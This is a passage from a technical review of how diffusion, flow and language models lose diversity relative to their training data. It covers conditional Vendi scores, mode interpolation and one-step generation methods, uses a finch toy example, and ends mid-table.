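If a model generates four pictures, two for "Gouldian finch" and two for "zebra finch", and the two species names count as completely different, the matrix of conditions has two eigenvalues of ½ and an entropy of log 2. If all four pictures are completely different, the combined matrix has four eigenvalues of ¼ and an entropy of log 4. The difference between the entropies is log 2, which gives a score of 2, the number of distinct pictures per species. If the model repeats one picture for each species, the two entropies are equal and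 the score is 1. The ordinary Vendi score would still be 2, because the species look different. With a similarity of 0.5 between the two pictures of each species, the conditional score is about 1.75.

The method works with one picture per caption only because it can compare pictures whose captions are similar. If no two captions counted as similar, every model would score 1 regardless of its pictures. The score would equal the ordinary Vendi score if all captions counted as identical.

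### The gap between models and data

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, used this score to compare generated outputs with real ones under matching conditions. For ImageNet the condition was the class, and for MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it was a caption. They used DINOv2 features for the pictures. The table gives their scores for two sample sizes:

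| Condition | Pictures from | 2,500 samples | 20,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class | Real photographs | 17.5 | 54.2 |
| | DiT-XL-2 | 17.0 | 50.0 |
| | LDM | 16.7 | 47.9 |
| | ADM | 5.8 | 22.5 |
| | BigGAN | 5.3 | 17.0 |
| MS-COCO caption | Real photographs | 13.9 | 40.5 |
| | SDXL | 12.0 | 30.3 |
| | U-ViT, deep version | 11.6 | 29.9 |
| | U-ViT | 11.5 | 29.5 |
| | PixArt-Σ | 10.9 | 25.3 |

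BigGAN is a GAN, and the others are diffusion models. Every model scored below the real photographs at every sample size.

The same held for language models. Wu and Farnia chose OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo because their training text is public. They gave each model three tokens from that text and compared the next two tokens it produced with the two that followed in the text. When the models sampled each token from their full probability distribution, they scored 8% to 12% below the training text at 20,000 samples. When they always took the most probable token, they scored 31% to 35% below it. Versions with about seven billion parameters still fell 10% to 12% short with full sampling. Longer prefixes, which leave fewer valid continuations, narrowed the gap, and longer continuations widened it.

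A simple word count gave the same ranking. The countries named in the training text were as varied as 54 equally common ones. For OLMo's output, the figure was 42 with full sampling and 27 when the model always chose the most probable token. In the latter case, the United Kingdom and the United States made up 40% of all country mentions, compared with 13% in the training text.

### Reweighting the outputs

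Wu and Farnia also tried to narrow the gap without retraining. Their method generates ten continuations for each prefix and weights them equally. It then adjusts the weights to raise the conditional entropy, while keeping the result close to the original set and the total weight for each prefix fixed. They prove that conditional entropy is a concave function of the distribution, which makes the problem convex, so any local optimum is global.

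The score rose by only 3% to 4%, for example from 366 to 377 for OLMo. In a separate test with the prompt "A vibrant city in Northern America is", Vancouver's share dropped from 19.8% to 13.7%, and Miami's rose from 1.8% to 4.6%. The method can only shift weight between answers that the model has already produced, so it can't restore a missing mode.

Raising the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the probabilities before each draw, can increase entropy much further. At a temperature of about 1.9, OLMo matched the entropy of its training text, but its precision was 0.930, compared with 0.979 for reweighting. Wu and Farnia also scored the text with an independent language model. The average negative log-likelihood was 4.68 for real text, 4.94 for high-temperature text and 3.71 for reweighted text. Wu and Farnia count reweighting's low figure in favour of their method, but it means that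 the reweighted text is much more predictable than real text. By this measure, the high-temperature text is closer to the data.

Nudging each SDXL picture toward a higher score during sampling raised the model from 30.3 to 32.3, closing about a fifth of its gap.

### Other explanations for the gap

Guidance narrows outputs, so it could account for part of the gap. The ImageNet pictures came from Stein and colleagues' collection, in which the DiT-XL-2 samples used guidance of 1.5. The ADM samples used none, and BigGAN is not a diffusion model, so guidance can't be the whole explanation. For SDXL, Wu and Farnia don't give the strength of classifier-free guidance, which text-to-image models normally use. (Their label "without guidance" refers to their own entropy method.)

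ADM's conditional score is puzzling. Stein and colleagues measured a recall of 0.85 for ADM and 0.84 for DiT-XL-2, yet ADM's conditional score is less than half of DiT-XL-2's. The two measures can disagree, but such a large difference makes it unwise to rank the models by the conditional score alone.

SDXL might also differ from the MS-COCO photographs because its training data included pictures from other sources. U-ViT gives a fairer comparison because it was trained on MS-COCO, and its gap is about the same size. The language models provide the cleanest test because their training text is known and no guidance is used.

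The measured shortfall depends on sample size. Wu and Farnia prove that a finite sample underestimates conditional entropy on average, and that the estimate rises as the sample grows. SDXL's shortfall grew from 13% with 2,500 pictures to 25% with 20,000, and DiT-XL-2's grew from 3% to 8%. Using equal sample sizes makes the comparison fair, but the percentages still depend on the size chosen.

The choice of features affects the scores even more. When Wu and Farnia replaced their usual text features with features from another network, T5, the score of OLMo's training text fell from 339 to 50. The shortfall with full sampling rose from 12% to 20%, though the order stayed the same. Features can also fail to capture a difference in variety. With features from MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, Stein and colleagues' two DiT-XL-2 sets scored 1.08 and 1.07 per class, although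 one was visibly much less varied.

### Narrowing without averaging

The gap is good evidence that these models narrow the conditional distribution, since it appears with several kinds of model, condition and feature, but it doesn't show how they narrow it. Suppose two finches count as identical if their heads have the same colour and as completely different otherwise. The correct model then scores 1.84. A model that draws only black heads or only blends scores 1. A model that draws black heads, red heads and blends equally often scores 3, which is higher than the data's score, although a third of its birds are blends, which don't occur in the data.

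Separating these cases requires checking whether the outputs are valid. Stein and colleagues asked people to tell real pictures from generated ones. For DiT-XL-2, people were wrong 29% of the time with weak guidance and 33% with strong guidance, where guessing would give 50%. The strongly guided set, which was narrower, was slightly harder to recognise as generated, which would be unexpected if it consisted of blends.

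A model's outputs can vary less than its training data even without averaging. Language models can't blend two answers when they draw one token at a time, yet their outputs still vary less than their training text.

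## What diffusion and flow models average, and what they do not

Diffusion and flow models are trained on squared error, and the best prediction under squared error is an average. They can still produce sharp, varied images because each average covers only the clean images that could have produced a particular noisy image, and the model uses that average to set the direction of its next small step.

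### The denoiser

To make a training example, one takes a clean picture x, chooses a noise level s and adds random noise:

$$y=x+s\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

(Many versions also shrink the picture as they add noise, which does not change the argument.) A network called the *denoiser* receives y and s, plus the condition if there is one, and has to predict x. Under squared error, its best answer is

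$$D(y,s)=\mathbb E[x\mid y].$$

This is the earlier result about the best single answer, with the noisy picture now part of the condition. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (Stančević and Ambrogioni, 2025) shows that the part of the error no network can remove is the variance of the clean pictures compatible with the noisy one.

For the finch, shrink the two clusters to single points, +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the odds of black against red for a noisy value y are (7/3)·exp(2y/s²), and the mean is

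$$D(y,s)=\tanh\!\Big(\frac{y}{s^2}+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac73\Big).$$

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1.

| Noise level s | Prediction at y = −1 | Prediction at y = 0 | Prediction at y = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 1 | −0.52 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | −0.998 | 0.40 | 0.9997 |

At noise level 10, the denoiser returns roughly the class mean for all three noisy values (−1, 0 and +1), because the noise hides the head colour. At 0.5, it returns almost exactly the right colour for −1 and +1. The prediction for 0 stays at 0.4, because 0 is equally far from both colours and so gives no information about which is right, but almost no noisy bird has that value at low noise. The part of the error that no network can remove falls from 0.84, the variance between head colours, to almost nothing.

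### The velocity field

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and lowers s gradually, so it needs a rule for moving y. If the clean bird x were known, the rule would be simple. As s rises, y = x + sε moves away from x at the rate ε, which equals (y − x)/s. The model does not know x, so it takes the mean over all the birds compatible with y:

$$v(y,s)=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{y-x}{s}\,\Big|\,y\Big]=\frac{y-D(y,s)}{s}.$$

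This is the *velocity field*, and generation follows it backwards, from high noise to low. Many papers instead use the *score*, (D − y)/s², which contains the same information and points toward more probable noisy data.

Flow models usually mix noise ε and data x along a straight line, z = (1 − t)ε + tx, and the network learns to predict the velocity x − ε from z and t. Under squared error, the best prediction is again a mean, here of the velocities for all pairs of noise and picture whose lines pass through z at time t.

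It is not obvious that an average of velocities leads to the right pictures. The reason lies in the *continuity equation*:

$$\frac{\partial p_s(y)}{\partial s}=-\nabla\cdot\big(v(y,s)\,p_s(y)\big),$$

where p_s is the distribution of noisy pictures at level s, and ∇· measures the net flow out of a point. In words, probability never appears or vanishes, so the amount in any region changes only by what crosses its border.

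The noisy versions of a single bird x spread out with velocity (y − x)/s, so they satisfy this equation. Multiply it by the bird's probability p(x) and add up over all birds. The left side becomes the change in p_s(y), and the flow on the right becomes

$$\sum_x p(x)\,p_s(y\mid x)\,\frac{y-x}{s}=p_s(y)\sum_x p(x\mid y)\,\frac{y-x}{s}=p_s(y)\,v(y,s),$$

where the first step is Bayes' rule. The mean velocity therefore carries exactly as much probability across every border as the separate velocities do together.

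A sampler that starts with the right distribution of noisy pictures and follows the exact field therefore has the right distribution at every lower noise level, and ends with the distribution of the data. The argument doesn't depend on how common a picture is, so a mode with 1% of the probability keeps its 1%. In a conditional model, each mean is taken only over pictures with the given condition, and the sampler ends with p(x|c).

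### Following two finches

The next table traces two starting points along the exact path. Each cell lists the position y, then the denoiser's prediction at that point.

| Noise level s | Start at −4 | Start at −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.00, predicts 0.37 | −6.00, predicts 0.35 |
| 1 | −0.14, predicts 0.28 | −0.46, predicts −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.17, predicts 0.80 | −0.44, predicts −0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.83, predicts 1.00 | −0.89, predicts −1.00 |
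| 0 | 1 (black) | −1 (red) |

Both paths start toward nearly the same blend, and going all the way there in a single step would produce the blend itself. As the noise falls, the small difference between the paths changes which birds are plausible, so the predictions diverge.

Paths in one dimension can't cross, so the lowest 30% of the starting points lead to red heads and the other 70% to black. At noise level 10, the boundary lies at about −4.87. In practice, samplers start from pure noise centred on 0, whereas the noisy finches are centred on 0.4. Because of this mismatch, starting at level 10 would give 69% black heads, and starting at level 80 would give 69.8%.

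Some samplers add fresh noise at every step and compensate by moving further towards the prediction. With an exact field, they also end with the data distribution, but a given noisy picture no longer has a fixed outcome. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, shows that the chance of ending in a class then equals the probability of that class given the noisy picture. For example, a finch at −0.35 at noise level 1 has a 54% chance of becoming black with fresh noise, while the deterministic path always makes it red because it is among the lowest 30% of noisy values at that level. Both samplers produce 70% black heads overall.

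### Speciation

The noise level at which a sample commits to one class or cluster is called *speciation*. For two equally common points at +1 and −1, the distribution of noisy values has one peak when the noise level s is above 1 and two when it is below 1. The velocity is zero at each peak, so each peak satisfies y = tanh(y/s²), which has a solution other than 0 only if s is below 1.

When 70% of the birds have black heads, the single hump drifts towards black as the noise falls. A separate red hump appears near −0.68 when the noise level reaches about 0.74. The red-headed birds have 30% of the probability at every noise level, but above that level their noisy versions form only a shoulder on the larger hump.

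Individual birds commit to a colour more gradually. If we count a noisy bird as committed when one colour has a probability of at least 11/12, about 11% of noisy birds are committed at noise level 2 and 93% at noise level 0.5.

Generation settles on one option at much higher noise levels when a picture has many pixels, because each pixel adds evidence. Suppose all d values in a picture are +1 for a black-headed bird and −1 for a red-headed one. Averaging them reduces the noise from s to s/√d, so the average behaves like the single-number finch at that lower noise level. The red hump then appears at s = 0.74√d, which is 41 for the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour picture.

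Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, consider more general Gaussian mixtures in which the squared distance between class centres is proportional to d. Let λ be that squared distance divided by the variance of each noisy cluster. For two equally common classes, the log-odds of the correct class have mean λ/2 and standard deviation √λ. The class is therefore clear when λ is well above 1 and hidden when it is well below 1, with the transition at λ around 1, where the noise level is proportional to √d.

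In models that shrink the picture by a factor of e^(−t) while adding noise, the same transition happens at t ≈ ½ ln d, as Biroli and colleagues had found earlier. As d grows, the transition becomes narrower relative to t, but its width relative to the noise level stays the same. How sudden the decision looks therefore depends partly on whether it is plotted against time or noise level.

The result carries over to data made of discrete symbols. Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, consider N values of +1 or −1, each of which flips with a small probability β/2 per step. They derive the speciation time

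$$t_S=\frac{\ln\Lambda}{2\beta},$$

where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of covariances between different values, and grows in proportion to N. For a 70/30 mixture, Λ is 0.84 times what it would be for equal classes, which hardly changes the logarithm. Their approximation neglects the pull towards the more common class.

### Commitment in trained models

Khilar measured when a picture's class is decided during generation in NVIDIA's EDM, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. He paused 320 pictures at each of 12 noise levels, restarted them 12 times from each level with different noise, and used a separate classifier to label the 46,080 results. He counted a picture as decided at a given level if, at that level and every lower one, at least 11 of the 12 restarts had the same label as the picture's own final outcome.

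The choice between a vehicle and an animal was settled at a median noise level of 2.4, and the exact class at a median of 1.1. Both levels are far below 41, presumably because real classes overlap and differ much less than all-black and all-red pictures do.

Handke and colleagues found a similar order in other models. They tracked how uncertain the class of a noisy picture remained as the noise fell. In a model trained on ImageNet, tiger sharks became recognisable at higher noise levels than paintbrushes. For the prompt "A wooden chair", Stable Diffusion 1.5 determined some details the prompt didn't mention, such as blue walls, early and others, such as a window or a cat, later.

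In theory, these models produce the right pictures in the right proportions, but trained models only approximate this. EDM generated too many horses and cars and too few birds and deer. With its standard sampler, the class frequencies were off by about 10% on average, and a coarser sampler made the error larger. When Khilar reweighted the real pictures to match the model's class frequencies, they separated into classes in nearly the same way as the model's samples. Apart from a small shift in timing, the two agreed across pairs of classes about as closely as two halves of the real data did.

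This suggests that EDM's main error in choosing classes is getting their proportions wrong. Khilar also nudged the coarser sampler towards the correct proportions. After two rounds, the average error in the class frequencies had fallen from about 13% to 5% by his own classifier, and 5% is roughly the error expected from chance alone with 2,500 pictures. By an independent classifier, the error fell from 12% to 7%. FID barely changed, from 12.93 to 12.98. His method tracks only which classes the sampler chooses, so it would not detect a loss of variety in style or texture within a class.

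DDPM, an older diffusion model, was worse. Frogs made up 19% of its pictures, and dogs and ships about 6% each, although each of the ten classes makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. Its classes also separated at noise levels about 20% too low, even after the correction for class proportions. Khilar takes this as a sign that the model's classes are broader and overlap more than the real ones.

### Why networks smooth the field

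The final picture can still be an average if the network learns the field imperfectly. At noise level s, the steepest slope of the finch's denoiser is 1/s². When s is 0.1, the prediction rises from −0.76 to +0.76 over a distance of 0.02, and at lower noise the change is even more abrupt. A network that varies smoothly with its input has trouble reproducing such a jump.

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works out what happens when it fails. His training set has just two points, at +1 and −1. He fitted small networks with weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights, and found that the jump became a straight ramp. Written as a denoiser, the learned function is close to

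$$\tilde D(y,s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{y}{1-\kappa s} & \text{if } |y|\le 1-\kappa s,\\[1ex] \pm1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with the sign of y in the second case. A smaller κ means a wider ramp.

A path that starts on the ramp at position y and noise level s stays on it and ends at y/(1 − κs), between the two points. With κ = 2, a noisy finch that starts at 0.2 with noise level 0.25 ends at 0.4, a blend of the two points. The exact field would take it to +1.

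This barely raises the training loss. At low noise, the ramp begins κ noise standard deviations from each point, so only about 2.3% of noisy training birds lie on it when κ = 2, and 0.13% when κ = 3. The same percentages of samples end up between the colours. Chen proves that, at low noise, ramps of this kind are almost the smoothest functions that keep the loss below a given small value.

Chen argues that smoothing also helps a model produce new pictures, by filling the gaps between training examples. The exact field for a finite training set leads only to the pictures in that set, so a model that learned it perfectly would only copy them. Filling gaps is useful among black-headed birds, where it gives new shades of black, but between black-headed and red-headed birds it gives a bird that does not exist.

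### Mode interpolation

Aithal, Maini and colleagues showed in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) that diffusion models produce such blends. They trained one on 50,000 numbers drawn from three bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Neighbouring clusters were twenty standard deviations apart, as in the finch example. Among 100 million generated numbers, some fell between the clusters, where there was no training data.

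These errors became rarer with more training data and with more sampling steps. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made them much rarer in the wider gap. In a test with 25 clusters on a square grid, blends appeared only between nearest neighbours.

The most informative test was a control in which Aithal and colleagues kept the sampling procedure but replaced the network with the exact score, which they could calculate for these bell curves. No samples then fell between the clusters, which shows that the learned field caused the blends. When plotted, the network's score had a gentle slope where the true score has a sharp jump.

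*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) added evidence by deliberately changing the smoothness of the learned score. In a similar test with three clusters, stronger weight regularisation and a smaller training set each made the score smoother and increased the number of samples between clusters.

The evidence is less direct for pictures. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on simple pictures of a triangle, a square and a pentagon, where each shape appeared with probability one half and never more than once. About 5% of the model's pictures contained the same shape twice. In a picture with two squares, both squares are sharp, so the picture is not an average of pixels. They argue that the blending happens in the network's internal representation, where these pictures lie between two groups of valid ones. Their evidence is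 a two-dimensional map of that representation, which is weaker evidence than the control with the exact score.

A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with extra and missing fingers. Aithal and colleagues explain these errors in the same way, but nobody can calculate the exact score for the distribution of all hands, so the decisive control experiment can't be run. Bhosale and colleagues found that faulty hands were more common when the measured error in the score was larger (R² = 0.44), but other causes could also produce this correlation.

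In the last steps of generation, the denoiser's predictions settle for valid samples but keep changing for samples that end between modes. Discarding the generated numbers with the most variable predictions removed 95% of these blends and kept 98% of the valid numbers. For pictures of hands, the same method removed 80% of the faulty ones and kept 81% of the good ones, based on about 130 manually labelled examples.

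Filtering matters more if generated data become training data. When Aithal and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, the number of blends grew. By the twentieth model, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one.

### Sharpening the field

Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, correct the learned score during sampling. They evaluate the network at slightly shifted inputs to estimate how quickly the score's slope changes, then subtract a multiple of this second derivative from the score. This makes the score steeper between modes and changes it little elsewhere.

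Out of 100,000 samples, the method reduced the number that landed between clusters from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two. On the shapes, it reduced the share of pictures with a repeated shape from 6.0% to 2.1%, but blank or mostly noisy pictures rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. This increase offset the improvement, leaving the share of good pictures almost unchanged, at 92.1% before and 92.0% after.

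Bhosale and colleagues instead change the training by adding a penalty that is large when the learned score has a small slope, with more weight at low noise. Computing the full slope takes too much computation for images, so they estimate it from the variance that the network predicts for each pixel. In their one-dimensional test, the root-mean-square error of the score fell from 10.6 to 7.8, and the share of samples between clusters fell from 0.0052% to 0.0027%. With 25 clusters in two dimensions, that share fell only slightly, from 1.18% to 1.08%.

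The next table gives the percentage of faulty pictures. The pixel model generates pictures directly, while the latent model generates a compressed version that a second network turns into a picture.

| Pictures | Pixel model | Pixel model with penalty | Latent model | Latent model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 29.5 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Playing cards | 22.4 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Hands | 23.3 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
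| Chessboards | 71.0 | 56.0 | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The pixel models gained the most, but they were weak to begin with. All four had an FID above 100, and the penalty lowered it substantially for shapes and cards, so some of the improvement may come from better training in general. The rate of faulty hands without the penalty is also uncertain, since another experiment in the paper found 11.0% without the penalty and 5.0% with it.

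Neither method distinguishes harmful blends from useful ones. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* that a remedy should make this distinction. Intermediate skin tones are valid and add variety to pictures of hands, but intermediate finger positions can give a hand the wrong number of fingers. Their method needs a set of labels chosen so that blends between them are invalid. At each step, a classifier picks the label that best fits the noisy picture, and the sampler moves the picture further towards that label. For the finch, the labels would be "black head" and "red head", and the shades within each colour could still vary.

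This reduced faulty pictures by 74% and 73% on two sets of shapes and by 45% on hands. Pushing towards a label fixed in advance helped much less. It reduced faulty pictures by 11% on one set of shapes and 18% on hands, and increased them by 2% on the other set of shapes. A fixed label can conflict with what the starting noise already makes likely, and the sampler then has to make large corrections, which are less accurate.

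The effect on variety is disputed. Triaridis and colleagues report that recall on ImageNet did not fall significantly. Bhosale and colleagues say that the method causes mode collapse, and cite a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.23 for it, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for their own latent model. But these figures come from different underlying models, so they don't show how much either method changed recall. Bhosale and colleagues also compare their latent model with and without their penalty, which raised precision from 0.56 to 0.68 and recall from 0.41 to 0.51.

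## Generation in one or a few steps

Each step of a diffusion or flow sampler runs the whole network, and samplers often take 50 or more steps. Taking fewer steps cuts the time almost proportionally, but an exact flow is guaranteed to reach the data distribution only if its steps are very small. An ordinary flow model that takes a single large step fails by mode averaging, producing the average of the possible outputs.

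### One plain step

A flow model learns the mean of the velocity x − ε at each point z = (1 − t)ε + tx between noise ε and data x. At the start, t is 0 and z is pure noise, which contains no information about the picture. The mean of x is then the class mean m, so the velocity is m − ε, and a step over the whole path leads to

$$\varepsilon+(m-\varepsilon)=m .$$

The noise cancels, so every finch ends at 0.4. In *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models*, Frans, Hafner and colleagues (2024) make the same point about any data with several modes, and stress that it holds even for a perfectly trained network. Their flow model's FID on ImageNet was 17.3 with 128 steps, 108.2 with four and 324.8 with one.

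A second step already brings some variety back. Shrink the two head colours to single points again. The first half-step takes ε to 0.2 + 0.5ε, so half the difference between starting points survives. The second goes all the way to the denoiser's prediction from there, which is tanh(ε + 0.82). The same calculation for four steps gives the third row:

| Equal plain steps | Outputs between −0.8 and 0.8 | Outputs on the red side of 0 |
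|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 58% | 21% |
| 4 | 7% | 26% |
| Exact path | 0% | 30% |

Large plain steps therefore produce blends and give the rarer colour less than its share. Both errors vanish as the steps get smaller.

### Learning the average velocity

A network could avoid this by learning where each path ends instead of the direction in which it sets off. Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, do this with a method called *MeanFlow*. Their network learns the average velocity between time t and a later time r:

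$$u(z_t,t,r)=\frac{1}{r-t}\int_t^r v(z_\tau,\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The name MeanFlow is misleading here, because the method averages velocity over time along one path, whereas blending comes from averaging different pictures. A step of length 1 with the average velocity takes each starting point exactly to the end of its own path.

For the finch, the top 70% of starting points, those above −0.52, lead to black heads, and the rest lead to red ones. From ε = 0, the plain velocity is 0.4 and the average velocity is 1. From ε = −1, the plain velocity is 1.4, but the path bends back and ends at −1, where it began, so the average velocity is 0.

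Computing the integral during training would mean running the sampler for every example. Geng and colleagues instead multiply the definition by r − t and differentiate with respect to t along the path, which gives

$$u(z_t,t,r)=v(z_t,t)+(r-t)\,\frac{d}{dt}u(z_t,t,r).$$

(Their paper runs time from data to noise, which reverses a sign.) The right-hand side is the training target. In it, the network's own derivative replaces du/dt, and the velocity x − ε of a single training pair replaces v. They prove that any function satisfying this identity is the true average velocity. So at the exact optimum, one step gives the same pictures as the exact flow and keeps the whole class distribution.

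A trained network falls short of this. In the finch example, it may produce blends where the correct output jumps from −1 to +1, at ε = −0.52. A smooth network turns this jump into a ramp, as in Chen's experiments, and a ramp of width 0.1 would make about 3.5% of the birds blends. Many-step samplers build up the same jump over many runs of the network, but a one-step model has to produce it in a single pass.

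The training target is also very noisy. The follow-up paper *Improved Mean Flows* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the derivative magnifies the random difference between x − ε and its mean. The paper replaces x − ε inside the derivative with the network's own estimate of the mean velocity, which lowers FID from 32.69 to 29.42 for a model trained without guidance. With further changes, the largest model reaches a one-step FID of 1.72, half that of the largest original MeanFlow. FID alone doesn't show how much of this gain in overall quality comes from greater variety.

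### Making large steps agree with small ones

The *shortcut models* of Frans and colleagues take the step size d as an extra input. One step of size 2d has to land where two steps of size d would:

$$s(z,t,2d)=\tfrac12\,s(z,t,d)+\tfrac12\,s(z',t+d,d),\qquad z'=z+d\,s(z,t,d).$$

At the smallest step size, the network trains on the ordinary squared error of a flow model. At each larger size, it learns to match the result of two of its own steps of half that size. Seven doublings increase the step from 1/128 of the path to the whole path.

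The second small step starts where the first one landed, not at a point on the line to the training picture. The target is therefore fixed once z is known, so squared error has no alternatives to average. If all the equations held exactly, one large step would give the same output as 128 plain ones, which is very close to that of the exact flow, so the class distribution would be almost fully preserved.

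Errors can build up over the doublings. On ImageNet, FID was 15.5 with 128 steps, 28.3 with four and 40.3 with one. Frans and colleagues looked at the images and describe the faults as errors in fine detail, with little of the blur and collapse of plain flow models.

Guidance is another possible source of lost variety, because its strength is fixed before training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* that guidance compounds. If each doubling of the step size applies a scale of 1.5, a one-step model behaves as if the scale were 1.5⁷, or about 17. But Frans and colleagues describe applying guidance only at the smallest step size, in which case it would not compound. Nguyen and colleagues propose making the scale an input to the network, which is useful whether or not guidance compounds.

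### Copying a slower teacher

*Distillation* trains a fast student network to imitate a slow, already trained teacher. In *progressive distillation*, the student learns to cover two of the teacher's steps in one, then becomes the teacher for the next round. If the teacher adds no fresh noise, each starting point leads to a single endpoint, so a student trained with squared error again has only one target for each input. A student that copied the teacher exactly would keep its distribution, including any narrowing caused by guidance. In the comparison by Frans and colleagues, progressive distillation reached a one-step FID of 35.6, a little better than their own method.

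*Distribution matching distillation* (DMD) does not specify which image the student should produce from each noise input. It trains the student to reduce the reverse KL divergence between its output distribution and the teacher's, so a student at the exact optimum would keep all of the teacher's variety. But reverse KL penalises a missing mode only lightly, so a student that falls short of the optimum will tend to drop modes.

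In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) measured the loss of variety in a DMD version of SDXL. They generated 100 pictures for each of five prompts, such as "cute puppy", and computed the average distance between pictures with DreamSim, a neural-network measure of how different two images look. The last column of the table shows the results of their remedy, in which the original model takes the first of the four steps and the distilled model takes the other three.

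| Measure | SDXL, 50 steps | Distilled, 4 steps | Original first step, then distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim distance | 0.337 | 0.264 | 0.350 |
| FID | 12.74 | 15.52 | 10.79 |
| Seconds per picture | 9.22 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They found the remedy by looking at the finished picture each model predicts at every intermediate step. The distilled model settled the composition in its first step, while the original needed about 30% of its steps. Combining the two models gave more varied pictures than the original on average, though not for beaches or people. However, this requires keeping both models in memory. Where that is impossible, skipping the distilled model's first step also helps. This lowered FID to 10.12, but the pictures matched their prompts slightly less well.

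A plain first step restores variety, even though it heads for the mean, because it goes only part of the way. For the finch, the first of four plain steps takes ε to 0.1 + 0.75ε, so three-quarters of the difference between starting points remains when the student takes over and determines the colour. Variety was greatest when the original model used almost no guidance in that step, which may be why the combination could produce more variety than the original model alone.

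Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, repeated the experiment with tighter control. They took a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and replaced its first step with the teacher's path over the same interval. Variety, measured as one minus the average similarity between pictures for the same prompt, rose from 0.214 to 0.312, above the guided teacher's 0.269. The last three steps were unchanged, so they evidently preserve variety if it is present after the first step.

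Their remedy adds 72,192 trainable parameters, about 0.004% of the network, instead of using the second model. These parameters act only in the first step and are trained to make it match the teacher's average velocity over that interval, which is the quantity MeanFlow learns. Variety rose to 0.294 and FID fell from 37.4 to 33.5, while scores for prompt match and predicted human preference fell by about 1%. The same method worked on two other image models and on a video model, though quality dropped more noticeably on the video model.

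### Five groups per class

In *SubFlow*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to restore variety by making the condition more specific. They computed features of the ImageNet training pictures with the DINOv3 network and sorted each class into five groups with *k-means*, which assigns every point to the nearest of k centres. The one-step model receives the group number as well as the class. To generate a picture, they draw a group at random, in proportion to its share of the class, and draw the noise as usual.

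They added this to three one-step methods, each with a network of 131 million parameters. SoFlow is a recent relative of MeanFlow.

| Model, one step | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow | 6.17 | 70.35% | 43.45% |
| MeanFlow with groups | 5.86 | 69.04% | 48.84% |
| Shortcut model | 40.3 | 50.09% | 37.05% |
| Shortcut model with groups | 38.2 | 47.45% | 39.36% |
| SoFlow | 4.85 | 70.99% | 47.78% |
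| SoFlow with groups | 4.26 | 71.45% | 49.43% |

Recall and FID improved in all three cases, but precision fell slightly in two of them. The same starting noise with different group numbers produced mushrooms of different species and pizzas with different toppings.

The control experiments used a smaller MeanFlow model. Without groups, its recall was 43.51% and its FID 18.70. K-means groups improved these to 46.54% and 18.49, while randomly assigned groups left them almost unchanged at 43.92% and 18.80. The gain therefore comes from the content of the groups, not from the extra input. Drawing the five groups equally often raised recall further, to 48.22%, but worsened FID to 20.00. For finches, equal sampling would produce as many red heads as black ones whatever their shares in the data, and recall does not penalise this.

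Splitting each class into more than five groups raised recall only slightly and worsened FID and precision. Many ImageNet classes form a single compact cluster in feature space, so k-means cuts them into five rather arbitrary pieces. Lin and colleagues expect most of the benefit to come from the other classes, which have two to four clear clusters, but they report recall only for all 1,000 classes together.

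Recall can be high even when a model generates in one step. In one comparison, a larger one-step model called TiM reached 66% recall, about the same as the best models with 50 or 250 steps, though its precision was only 61%.

### Is the velocity field biased?

Lin and colleagues attribute the lost variety to "averaging distortion". The best velocity for a class is an average over its groups, weighted by how probable each group is given the noisy picture. They argue that common groups dominate this average, which biases the velocity field towards them, and that a sampler taking more steps only follows the biased field more accurately.

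The formula is right, but it does not imply a bias towards common modes. The weights change with the noisy picture, and for a finch near −1 at low noise they are almost entirely on red. By the continuity equation, a sampler that follows this average exactly produces each mode in the correct proportion.

Their own toy experiment is consistent with this. Each of its two classes has a common and a rare cluster in a 70 to 30 ratio, like the finch. Ordinary flow matching with 100 steps covered all four clusters, even though it uses the same average that is supposed to be biased. One-step MeanFlow concentrated on the common clusters and left some samples in the gaps. The network seems to have failed to learn a sharp jump. Groups would help, because a model that already has "red" as a condition no longer needs the jump.

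Their case rests mainly on what happened when MeanFlow took more steps on ImageNet:

| Steps | Precision | Recall | Precision with groups | Recall with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.35% | 43.45% | 69.04% | 48.84% |
| 2 | 80.82% | 38.91% | 77.18% | 46.86% |
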